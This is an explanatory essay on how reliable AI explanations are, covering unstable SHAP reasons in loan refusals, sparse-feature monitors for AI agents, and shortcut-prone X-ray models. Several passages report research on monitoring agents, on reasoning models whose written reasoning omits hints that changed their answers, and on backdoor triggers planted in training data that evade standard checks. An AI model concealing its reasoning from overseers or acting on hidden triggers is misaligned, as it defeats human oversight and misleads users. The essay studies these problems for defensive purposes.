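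Tatsat and Shater checked whether the probe depends on the features it lists. For GPT-OSS, deleting the top ten features reversed the tool-need prediction in 4 of 10 cases. For Gemma, deleting the top 200 reversed only 1 of 10. The test is small and covers only the probe, and they leave for future work the question of whether the same features influence what the agent does.

The method is still experimental. In October 2026, Mannix called it a "research setup" in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*.

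### Features that depend on the random start

The labels also describe features that depend partly on the random weights from which a sparse autoencoder's training begins. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features when they started from different random weights.

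Later in 2025, Song, Muhamed and colleagues reported in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that a suitable design can produce considerably more consistent features. They paired the features from two training runs and found an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 would mean identical sets. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, which counts the features with a close match instead of averaging over all pairs. Together, the two figures suggest that the instability depends partly on the design and on how strictly one defines a match. Tatsat and Shater also warn that the features behind their monitor may drift if the model version or the autoencoder's training method changes.

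This matters fairly little for a warning system, because the bank can retrain the probe and measure its errors again. It matters more for an audit trail. If the bank records that it blocked a payment because of feature 63,701, and the retrained autoencoder has no such feature, nobody can check whether the bank judges the next payment by the same standard.

Most of the evidence is against using sparse features to make monitors more accurate. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, a 2025 paper by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compared them with plain probes for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. It reported that plain linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of data they hadn't seen in training, while probes on a small number of sparse features did less well on such data. The Barclays results on familiar data agree with this,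 though on the new benchmark the sparse features did slightly better in one of the four comparisons.

The team then gave such autoencoders a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that by December 2025 the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them. Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team's main aim used to be to fully understand how models work, and that it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Two of the field's leading groups have thus adopted something like the limited-use position in their own work.

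### Reasons that a language model writes itself

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text anyone can read, which no loan model or X-ray network can do. Unlike a post hoc explanation, this text comes from the model itself, usually before the answer, and can affect the answer. It is still less complete than a readable model, because nothing guarantees that it contains everything that affected the answer.

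Researchers can measure some of what a model's written reasoning omits. They ask the model a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. If the answer changes to A with the hint, the hint evidently caused the change, and they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

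These percentages come from early 2025 models and from hints that a model can follow without working anything out. A model that has to write down its intermediate steps to solve a hard problem is less able to omit them. But newer models need to write down less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He adds that, according to OpenAI, the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both comparisons suggest that a reader of the reasoning will see a smaller part of what the model does, though neither measures an omission rate.

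Written reasoning can still serve a limited purpose. If an agent's reasoning mentions a plan to skip a compliance check, a supervisor should look into it, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the agent will do the check. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI trading agents, classes an agent's own reasoning as "management representation", an auditing term for what a company's managers tell the auditor. Auditors don't accept such statements without other evidence. A company that copied a language model's reasons into a refusal letter would be relying on them without that evidence.

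### When a tool outgrows its test

The limited-use position depends on people keeping to the limits, and the most obvious way to break them is to use a tool on new material. Kramár and colleagues tested one design, which they didn't choose, that wrongly flagged 1.12% of ordinary short coding questions. When they added very large amounts of harmless code to such questions, the rate rose to 82%. The chosen design's rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.23%, but nobody could have known which design would keep its error rate low without running the test.

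When people start using the output for a different purpose, the change is harder to notice because the tool and the material stay the same. Google DeepMind's team accepted a fairly high rate of false alarms on harmless security questions. That may be reasonable when a flag leads to a second check or a refused answer. If a company used the same flags to close accounts, it would shut out many security professionals, even though the published error rates would still be correct. Using the flags for a new action therefore requires new weights, a new threshold and probably a new test.

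Organisations have ordinary reasons to use a monitor for more than it was tested for. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* follows monitoring methods from developers to independent validators and then to auditors and supervisors, as the task changes from detecting failures to reconstructing and explaining them. A monitor that passed its test as an alarm can easily end up as evidence in an inquiry. Lindsey describes a similar demand at Anthropic, where investigations of unwanted behaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems, often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Investigators of a real incident have no labelled answer to check an explanation against.

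London's proposal to restrict AI systems to the tasks they have been tested on is modeled on drug regulation, which does not always keep drugs to their approved uses. Doctors in many countries may prescribe a drug for conditions that the regulator never approved it for, and they often do. When a drug fails, the patient's condition may reveal it, but if a bank sends Alice the wrong reasons, she will probably never find out.

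A bank can strengthen the limits by recording, for each method, who may see its output, what they may do with it and which test supports that use. Adding a user or a use would then require a new test. The bank can also keep the output away from everyone else, for example by not connecting its developers' SHAP tool to the system that writes refusal letters. It will be strongly tempted to connect them, because the law may require it to give a reason for a refusal, and the tool already produces a list of reasons for debugging.

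## Where unstable explanations come from

A bank that did connect its SHAP tool to its refusal letters would need to know why Alice's reasons changed on the second run. The remedy depends on whether the tool or the model was at fault. People argue about instability as if it were one thing, but it has at least four sources:

| Source | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random draws inside the method | Model, case and method |
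| Input | A trivial detail of the case | Model and method |
| Retraining | The model | Case and method |
| Choice of method | The method | Model and case |

Alice's model and application stayed the same, and so did the method, so her problem was sampling.

### Random sampling inside the method

LIME and the common versions of SHAP estimate their scores from random draws, much as a poll estimates support for a party. Suppose the exact scores for an applicant would be 0.30 for debt and 0.26 for income. Each sample gives a rough estimate of each score, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the errors are independent. With $n$ samples, the chance that income wrongly comes out ahead is about

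$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.30-0.26}{0.5\sqrt{2/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.

| Samples | Chance of the wrong order | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 41% |
| 400 | 13% | 22% |
| 2,500 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

For this pair, 25 times as much computation nearly removes the problem. If the scores were only 0.01 apart, the same reliability would take 40,000 samples, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. In practice, the errors in the two scores are not independent, since both scores come from the same draws. Flips are less common when the errors tend to go in the same direction, because they partly cancel, and more common when they tend to go in opposite directions.

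When debt and income have nearly equal scores, a change in their order does little harm to someone who reads the scores, because the two factors matter almost equally. It does more harm in a letter that names only one of them.

### Five explanations of one refusal

In the latest version of their paper, Hwang and colleagues identify Alice as record 187 in German Credit. (An earlier version gave her a different pair of lists, which also had no factor in common.) The model, a neural network for tables called FT-Transformer, put her probability of being a bad risk at 0.94. The researchers ran Kernel SHAP five times, each time with a new background sample of 100 people:

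| Factor | Lowest and highest score | Best and worst rank | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Length of loan | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

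Existing credit lines ranked second in one run, with a score of 0.084, but their median score was 0.004, so the change in rank was more than a swap between near-equal scores. After reading a letter based on that run, Alice could have closed accounts that hardly mattered in the other runs.

Alice is an extreme case. If we count a factor as stable when it ranks in the top three in at least four of the five runs, she has no stable factors, while the median applicant in German Credit has three. But a bank that runs the method only once can't tell whether the factors it gives an applicant are stable.

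Hwang and colleagues used two random seeds to separate noise in the method from differences between models. One seed controlled model training and the other controlled the choice of background sample. They changed one seed at a time, with five runs for each setting, on four datasets and five kinds of model. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than the method did on the two small datasets, German Credit (988 people) and Diabetes (392), but less on the two large ones, which had about 45,000 people each.

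This makes sense if extra data makes the model more stable but doesn't reduce the variation from a background sample of 100. These two sources of variation are not fully separated for German Credit, because the software also had to sample the groups of features, and the seed meant to control that sampling had no effect.

The researchers also needed a yardstick, since some disagreement between runs is inevitable. They generated artificial rankings by randomly disturbing a shared one, using a rule called the Mallows model:

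$$P(\text{ranking})\propto q^{\,\text{number of pairs in the opposite order}}$$

With $q$ between 0.3 and 0.5, each further reversed pair makes a ranking two to three times less likely. Their threshold was the lowest average disagreement between two such rankings over that range of $q$. For distances between lists of scores, they built a similar yardstick by splitting a fixed total at random among the features. The FT-Transformer gave these results with random background samples:

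| Dataset | Pairs of runs above the threshold for distance | Pairs above the threshold for the top three |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 0% | 30% |
| ACS Income | 0% | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0% | 49% |

The 28% in the right-hand column is the share of pairs of runs in which at least one of the top three reasons changed. The measure behind it is one minus the fraction of distinct factors that appear in both runs' lists. If one of three factors changes, the lists share two of four distinct factors, which gives 0.5. The threshold for German Credit was 0.298, so any change exceeds it. The figure is useful to a bank that prints three reasons, but it doesn't mean that 28% of explanations were as bad as random ones.

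The main reason was often more stable. On German Credit and Diabetes, the usual top factor ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, it ranked first in only 70.2%, and the main reason differed between two runs 42.9% of the time. A lender could therefore find the same method acceptable on one portfolio and unacceptable on another. The lender also couldn't use the model's confidence as a guide, because on Give Me Some Credit the explanations of very confident predictions sometimes varied more than those of uncertain ones.

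This noise has less effect on explanations of a model as a whole. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) found that overall SHAP rankings from 50 cases were already very similar to rankings from up to 600. An auditor may therefore get a stable account of what a model generally relies on, even when the same method gives Alice an unstable explanation.

### Why distances hide a change of reasons

The zeros in the table are a warning about how developers test stability. By Hwang and colleagues' formula, the lowest threshold for distance on German Credit works out at about 0.13. Suppose the third and fourth factors have scores of 0.042 and 0.038 and then trade places. The distance between the two explanations is

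$$\sqrt{0.004^2+0.004^2}\approx 0.006$$

which is far below the threshold, yet one reason has dropped out of the letter and another has replaced it. Even the jump in Alice's existing credit lines from 0.004 to 0.084 amounts on its own to a distance of only 0.08. The local Lipschitz measure has the same blind spot, which is why a bank does better to count changed reasons.

### Small changes of input

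Lin, Covert and Lee's limit on SHAP scores applies where a model is smooth. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, proved a version for models that are smooth for most pairs of nearby cases but not all:

1. Draw two cases at random that are no further apart than some radius $r$.
2. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the model's outputs for them differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them.
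3. Then, with probability at least $1-\beta$, their SHAP explanations satisfy

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le 2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

Here $d$ is the number of features. The limit for a single score has no $\sqrt d$, which appears here because the distance combines $d$ scores. The probability of failure, $\beta$, is at least as large as $\alpha$, because SHAP also runs the model on inputs with features removed, where the model may be less smooth.

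The guarantee limits how much the scores can change, but the order of the reasons can still change. Suppose a model's predicted risk changes by at most 5 percentage points per standard deviation, and two applicants are a quarter of a standard deviation apart. Their predicted risks can differ by at most 1.25 points, and each score by at most 0.025. From one applicant to the other, the debt score could still fall from 0.30 to 0.275 while the income score rose from 0.26 to 0.285, which would rank income above debt.

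Khan and colleagues also trained the same network with strong, weak and no limits on how fast its output could change as its input changed. Stronger limits produced more stable explanations from SHAP and two other methods that work by removing features. This supports the view that much instability of this kind comes from the model.

Their theorem doesn't show that an erratic model must have unstable explanations. For exact SHAP scores, that follows from the summing property. The scores for each case add up to its prediction minus the same baseline, so if two predictions differ, the scores have to differ too. The smallest change that makes up the difference is one spread evenly over all $d$ scores, which gives

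$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\ge\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\sqrt d}$$

If a model's predictions change sharply between similar inputs, faithful explanations of them must change too. For example, if the predictions for two almost identical applicants differ by 20 points and the model has 16 features, their explanations must be at least 0.05 apart.

A model can also switch which features it uses without changing its prediction. Suppose a decision tree checks savings for applicants under 30 and income for everyone else. Applicants aged 29 and 30 might get the same predicted risk, but a faithful explanation would give them different reasons. The 30-year-old may find that arbitrary, which would be a fair criticism of the model.

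Sometimes the explanation method causes the instability. For tabular data, LIME has an option that sorts each feature into ranges before fitting a linear model. Cases in the same ranges then receive identical explanations, but Khan and colleagues point out that two cases on either side of a boundary can receive completely different ones, however close the cases are and however smooth the model being explained is.

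By contrast, Breeden (2025) argues in *How Understanding Forecast Uncertainty Resolves the Explainability Problem in Machine Learning Models* that in lending, an unstable explanation is a symptom of a forecast that nobody should use. Breeden proposes that the lender first vary the applicant's details slightly and check how much the prediction changes, or how poorly LIME's linear approximation fits. The lender should ask for an explanation only if the forecast passes this test, and otherwise leave the decision to a simpler model such as logistic regression.

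That is a sensible rule for applicants in a region where the model is erratic, and it would send the case with the 20-point jump above to another model. But Breeden's measures of uncertainty and instability both rise where the model curves sharply, so some of the link between them is built in, and a model that is wrong but smooth would pass. The rule also doesn't address sampling. Alice's details never changed, so checking the model's behaviour around them could not reveal that a new background sample would change her reasons.

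### Retraining

When a bank retrains its model, its explanations may change even if each one is accurate for the model it describes. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on the same data with different seeds and explained the same test cases each time. The order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable. When each seed also changed the split between training and test data, 37% were unstable. Varying several things at once can therefore make retraining seem responsible for changes that partly come from explaining predictions for different people.

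In this case the instability accurately reflects the training process, because the data don't determine which of two related features the model should use. The features that sparse autoencoders find in language models vary similarly with the training seed. An applicant who reapplies after a routine update may still feel misled, since she spent the year acting on reasons that no longer apply.

### Two methods, two answers

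Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan for which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and towards approval in another.

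The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. They used enough samples that adding more hardly changed the scores, and for the seven features of COMPAS they ran SHAP on every possible group. Sampling noise therefore explains little of what they found:

| Data and methods | What the score measures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| News text, most pairs of methods | Same word in the same position in the top 11 | Below 0.1 |
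| News text, gradient and gradient × input | Same words in the top 11, in any order | 0.61 |
| Photographs, LIME and SHAP | Same top regions, in any order | 0.95 |
| Photographs, LIME and SHAP | Same region in the same position | 0.85 |
| Photographs, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | Correlation between rankings of all pixels | 0.001 |

These scores depend heavily on how many things a method has to rank. LIME and SHAP scored whole regions of each photograph, while the gradient methods scored every pixel. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, and random lists would share 71% on average, so a fairly high overlap means little. The order of the features is more informative. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants.

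Methods can disagree even about a model that anyone can read. Suppose a risk score is 2 times the debt ratio plus 0.5 times the number of late payments. An applicant has a debt ratio of 0.45 and four late payments, against averages of 0.40 and one:

| Method | What it measures | Debt ratio | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the score per unit of the feature | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input | Contribution compared with a value of zero | 0.9 | 2.0 |
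| SHAP | Contribution compared with the average applicant | 0.1 | 1.5 |

All six numbers are right, but the gradient ranks debt first and the other two methods rank late payments first. For a model like this, SmoothGrad gives the same scores as the gradient, and integrated gradients that start from zero give the same scores as gradient × input. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement within each of these pairs and strong disagreement between them. Much of the disagreement may therefore arise because the methods measure different things. This disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, so approximation errors may add to it.

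When explanations disagree, few practitioners seem to choose between them by asking which question they need answered. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations of the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. When the two disagreed, participants chose SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient × input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition, which tests its plausibility. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve disagreements, represents 12 of the 14 participants who said they had met the problem at work.

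In the chest X-ray tests by Elangovan and Ting, the choice of explanation method also changed which network looked most stable. The top two networks swapped places, but ResNet50V2 came last both times, so the ranking did not completely reverse, as they say it did. Their scores compare two stages of training, so the scores don't measure how far the two methods agree about one finished model. Both methods belong to the Grad-CAM family, although Elangovan and Ting want researchers to test with methods that have different mathematical foundations.

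Khan and colleagues' results support the broader point with less closely related methods. Using credit data from FICO, they scored how reliably applicants with similar data received similar explanations. LIME was more stable than SHAP for a neural network (0.506 against 0.130) but less stable for logistic regression (0.045 against 0.177). A vendor's claim that its method is stable therefore means little unless the vendor names the model it tested the method on.

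### What the remedies cost

More samples reduce sampling noise without reducing faithfulness, but they take time. On Give Me Some Credit, one of Hwang and colleagues' configurations took about 24 hours on a graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions, or roughly ten seconds each. If the time grows in proportion to the background sample, using all 36,000 training records instead of 100 would take about an hour per applicant. Some of the increases in sample size that the researchers tried also didn't reduce disagreement.

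Choosing the 100 people more carefully helps somewhat. Compress Then Explain picks a sample that closely resembles the full data. On Give Me Some Credit, it lowered the share of pairs of runs with different main reasons from 42.9% to 32.0%.

K-means, a popular shortcut, replaces the random sample with 100 typical profiles, each standing for a cluster of people. Its explanations barely change between runs because it compares the applicant with nearly the same artificial group every time. Hwang and colleagues compared these explanations with ones that used the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three reasons differed by more than the threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random samples. A bank could defend using the artificial group, but it should not present the stability as evidence that the reasons match those it would get by comparing the applicant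 with its real customers.

For decision trees and ensembles such as XGBoost, the TreeSHAP algorithm works through the branches of the trees instead of sampling feature groups. With a fixed background, it gives the same exact scores on every run without losing faithfulness. The bank still has to choose the background, and the scores still change when it retrains the model. TreeSHAP also doesn't work on neural networks.

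Smoothing can be applied to the explanation or to the model. SmoothGrad smooths the explanation, and the evidence is mixed on whether this makes it more or less faithful. Khan and colleagues instead smoothed the model by limiting how fast its output can change. The explanations can then be both stable and faithful, but they describe a different model, which the bank would have to validate again.

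Recalibration deals with another weakness of SHAP and LIME, which is that they run the model on inputs with parts missing. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that models were often badly calibrated on such altered inputs. Their method, ReCalX, divides the model's raw scores $z_k$ for each class by a number $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

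$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A larger $T$ makes the probabilities less extreme. ReCalX splits the share of features removed into ten ranges and learns a separate $T$ for each. The predicted class stays the same because dividing by $T$ doesn't change the order of the scores.

ReCalX made explanations less sensitive to tiny changes in the input. Across four image models and three explanation methods, it reduced the average change in the explanation by 3% to 23%. It also seemed to pick out more informative features. On an electricity dataset, the researchers removed the three features that SHAP ranked highest and retrained the model. Its loss, a measure of error, rose by 33% when they used the recalibrated ranking and by 24% when they used the original one.

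The set-up needs a few hundred validation cases, and the extra running time is only milliseconds. It is harder to judge how much faithfulness is lost. Retraining without a feature shows how much the task depends on it, but the original model may have depended on it more or less. The scores also describe the adjusted probabilities, so a bank that sets its cut-off on the original probabilities would be explaining slightly different numbers from those it used.

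Two further remedies change what the explanation is about. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) proposes DASH, a method for stabilising SHAP scores across equally good models. As with the averaging that Caraker and colleagues suggest, the result may not describe the particular model that refused Alice. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree about it. Practitioners would then not have to choose between methods, but methods that agree can both be wrong.

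### An experiment to find the main source

A bank can measure the sources in its own system before it pays for a remedy. Hwang and colleagues varied one seed at a time, so their experiment didn't cover every combination. A fuller version for refusal letters could go like this:

1. Pick 500 refused applicants and keep them the same throughout.
2. Train five models on the same data with different seeds.
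3. Explain every applicant five times with each model, changing every random choice inside the method.
4. Make a copy of each application with a trivial difference, such as £10 more income, and explain it with enough samples that repeated runs agree.
5. Explain the original applications with a second method, again with enough samples.
6. For each source, count how many applicants would receive different reasons in their letters.

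Steps 2 and 3 need 12,500 explanations. At ten seconds each, they would take about a day and a half on one graphics processor. For any single score, the results split into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(\phi\mid\text{model})\bigr]}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\phi\mid\text{model}]\bigr)}_{\text{retraining}}$$

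Suppose an applicant's debt score has a variance of 0.0009 between runs on the same model, and the five models' average scores have a variance of 0.0006. The second figure includes a fifth of the sampling variance, or 0.00018, and retraining accounts for the other 0.00042. Sampling therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the total variance of 0.00132, so the bank should start by increasing the number of samples.

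If the reasons change in step 4, the bank can test the model directly to find out whether the model or the explanation method is responsible. Suppose the explanation names debt for the original application and income for the copy. The bank replaces the debt figure in both applications with the same set of values from other applicants, runs the model on each version, and then does the same with income. If the predictions for the two applications respond differently, as the explanations imply, the model is erratic and the method has described it correctly. If they respond alike, the bank should suspect the method.

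Step 5 can show that two methods disagree, but running them more times won't show which one to use. The bank has to decide whether its letter should explain what sets the applicant apart from other people or what would happen if her circumstances changed slightly.

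## What a high accuracy score leaves unknown

Researchers have tested whether highly accurate models rely on sensible features and whether explanations become more stable as models improve, and neither assumption held up well. A bank that struggles to get stable explanations therefore has little reason to assume that a high accuracy score makes them unnecessary.

### Chest X-rays in the first year of COVID-19

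In 2020, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported very good results. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks and tested them on X-rays from other sources (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

Their first dataset copied the usual recipe. It had 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital and 408 with it, most of them cropped from figures in scientific papers. The second dataset looked safer because all the X-rays came from one region of Spain, although the positive and negative ones still came from different collections. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both:

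| Training data | AUC on held-back X-rays from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and published figures | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing and the second lost about 60%.

In the first dataset, anything that distinguished the two sources also predicted the diagnosis. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows, and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The team tested whether the letters affected the prediction by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted chance of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size raised it more in only about 4 of 1,000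 cases. The prediction for the positive X-ray fell, but only to 98.7%, so the network also used other features.

These networks came out of a rushed field, and better data collection, rather than a more sophisticated network, would have prevented much of the problem. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of versions and found that the architecture had little effect. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcuts as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no X-ray models fit for clinical use, and warns that adding more data doesn't necessarily help.

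In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) trained a model to predict which messages on Telegram, a messaging service, would be forwarded most. They then simulated an attacker who plants a rare phrase in up to 80% of the popular training messages and later adds it to any message he wants the model to rate as popular. The model rated 88% of these messages as popular, compared with 28% before the attack. Its accuracy on validation data containing the phrase rose from 73% to 89% because the phrase made the task easier, so anyone checking only accuracy would have thought the model was improving.

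### Accuracy and the stability of explanations

These cases show that an accurate model can be right for bad reasons. Accurate models might still have more stable explanations than inaccurate ones. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested this on tabular data, using 13 datasets for sorting cases into classes and 13 for predicting a number, on subjects ranging from spam and bicycle rentals to tumour genes.

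For each dataset, they repeated the following 100 times:

1. Split the data at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing.
2. Train each model on the 70% and measure its accuracy on the rest.
3. Rank the features by their importance to the model.

The study compared 14 ways of ranking features. Some came from the model itself, such as the weights of a linear model or the importance scores of XGBoost. Others were post hoc methods, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. If a method explained single cases, its scores were added up over the training set, so the study is about what a model relies on overall.

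One of their measures of stability is the average overlap between two rankings $A$ and $B$:

$$\text{AO}=\frac1k\sum_{d=1}^{k}\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}$$

Here $A_d$ is the set of the top $d$ features in ranking $A$, and $k$ is how far down the lists the comparison goes. Suppose one run ranks debt first, income second and job tenure third, and another swaps debt and income. The overlap is 0 for the top feature, 1 for the top two and 1 for the top three, so the average overlap is 2/3. Comparing only the sets of top three features would give 1, even though the main reason changed from debt to income.

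Stability was often low and varied widely between methods. On one genetic dataset, the overlap was above 0.9 for a random forest when the team ranked features by how much worse the forest did after each one was shuffled. Every other method scored below 0.3. Readable models were not consistently more stable, and in several cases a more complex model gave steadier rankings.

Gan and colleagues also report that the rankings were notably less stable than the predictions. The predictions may well have been more stable, but the gap between the scores overstates the difference because the two scales differ. For classification, they scored the stability of a prediction as $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the labels a case received across repeats. With two classes, a case that received each label half the time has $H=\ln 2$ and still scores 0.5. By contrast, two random rankings of the 13,244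 genes in the tumour dataset would have an average overlap close to 0 near the top of the list.

The team plotted stability against accuracy and fitted lines to the results. Within a dataset, most of the lines were flat and only two had a significant slope. One of those two came from a dataset on which the neural network did very badly at both prediction and stability. Across datasets, no method showed a significant link between stability and accuracy after the team corrected for the number of tests.

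This doesn't prove that accuracy has no effect on stability. The methods were about equally accurate on most datasets, which left little variation in accuracy to fit a line to. Several of them also explained the same neural network, so they had the same accuracy however stable they were. Still, methods with similar accuracy differed widely in stability on five of the classification datasets, as did the chest X-ray networks that Elangovan and Ting compared, so a bank can't infer one from the other.

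Each repeat also trained a new model on different cases, so the study doesn't measure how much an explanation changes when a bank reruns SHAP on one finished model, which was Alice's problem.

### A proof that test scores can miss a fault

The X-ray networks did badly as soon as someone tested them elsewhere. One might hope that a more thorough set of scores would have revealed the fault from the original data. Shakhovska and colleagues prove that for some faults no score can do this, however cleverly someone designs it. The proof builds two models that differ in a single weight:

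1. Take a model with score $s(x)$ and a feature $v$ that is zero in every case available for testing.
2. Make a second model by giving that feature a weight $W$, so that $s'(x)=s(x)+W\,v(x)$.
3. In testing, $v(x)=0$, so the two models give every case exactly the same score. Their accuracy, AUC and every other quantity that depends only on the test cases, the right answers and the models' outputs must therefore agree.
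4. In use, some cases have $v(x)=1$, and the second model's score for them shifts by $W$. If $W$ is large enough, its predictions change and its accuracy falls.

For example, suppose a loan form has a box for an emergency payment holiday, but no such scheme ran while the bank was collecting its test data. Two models each give an applicant a total of −1.2, which corresponds to a 23% chance of default. One of them also has a weight of +3 on the box, which has no effect while the box is unticked. When a scheme opens and she ticks the box, that model's total rises to 1.8 and its prediction to 86%, while the other model still predicts 23%.

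The team checked the result on an artificial problem with 12 features and an added column of zeros. The second model had a weight of 8 on that column, but its test predictions were identical to the first model's. When the column became active, the second model's accuracy fell from 82% to 41%. Even when the column varied slightly in testing (with a standard deviation of 0.1), the models' scores on one standard check differed by less than half a percentage point.

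This existence proof shows that such pairs of models are possible. Shakhovska and colleagues say they don't claim that deployed models typically contain an unused weight of this kind. Planted triggers are the clearest real example, and others are features that are rare in the test data and sensors that only turn on in an emergency.

The theorem also covers only tests that use cases like those in the test data. A tester who can run the model on inputs she chooses could tick the box and see the prediction jump. With 13 features, she could try each one in turn without seeing the weights. Shakhovska and colleagues infer that a buyer who can't see inside a vendor's model can't certify it against such faults before deployment, but this holds only if the buyer uses only ordinary test cases. For a language model, though, there are far too many possible trigger phrases to try them all.

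### What the proof means by an explanation

The proof might seem to support giving people explanations, but the usual ones would miss this fault too. For a linear model, the SHAP score of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=w_j(x_j-\bar x_j)$$

where $w_j$ is its weight, $x_j$ is its value for this person and $\bar x_j$ is its average. If nobody in the test data has ticked the box, both values are zero, so the score is zero whatever the weight. A bank could run SHAP on every test case and see no difference between the two models. To find the fault, someone has to read the weights themselves or measure how the score would respond if the box were ticked.

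Shakhovska and colleagues got the same result with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They adapted it to the Telegram task and planted a trigger phrase in a fifth of the training messages of one class. The trigger then worked 99% of the time, but the usual checks and integrated gradients showed almost no sign of it on clean messages. The researchers report this as a limitation of their method. They ran each setting only once, but the methods failed because the clean messages didn't contain the trigger, which would be true in any run.

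They also use "fidelity" to mean closeness to a trusted reference profile rather than faithfulness. A model's profile lists how strongly it responds to each feature. In the artificial problem, the first model was the reference, so its fidelity was 1.00, while the second model's fidelity was below 0.19.

The check can detect a change in what a model relies on, but it can't establish that the model relied on the right things to begin with, so someone has to supply a trustworthy reference. If a hospital had used the first COVID-19 network as its reference, a later copy that relied just as heavily on the letters would have scored close to 1.

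### A joint certificate

Shakhovska and colleagues propose a certificate that a model keeps only while it passes two checks. The first tests its predictions using conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. About 90% of these sets should contain the right label, and the model passes this check if the actual share, called the coverage, is at least 88%.

The second check compares the model's profile $\varphi$ with the reference profile $\varphi_0$:

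$$S=1-\cos(\varphi,\varphi_0)$$

$S$ is 0 if the two profiles have the same proportions, and it must not exceed 0.20. If either check fails, the system should decline to answer or pass the case to a person.

They tried this on 30,066 Telegram messages from 2026. The models trained on messages from January and then faced later months, when the topics had changed:

| Training messages | Month of test | Coverage | $S$ | Accuracy |
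|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | January | 95.3% | 0.128 | 86.7% |
| 300 | January | 90.6% | 0.330 | 72.4% |
| 4,000 | May | 81.0% | 0.128 | 66.3% |
| 300 | May | 84.3% | 0.330 | 61.0% |

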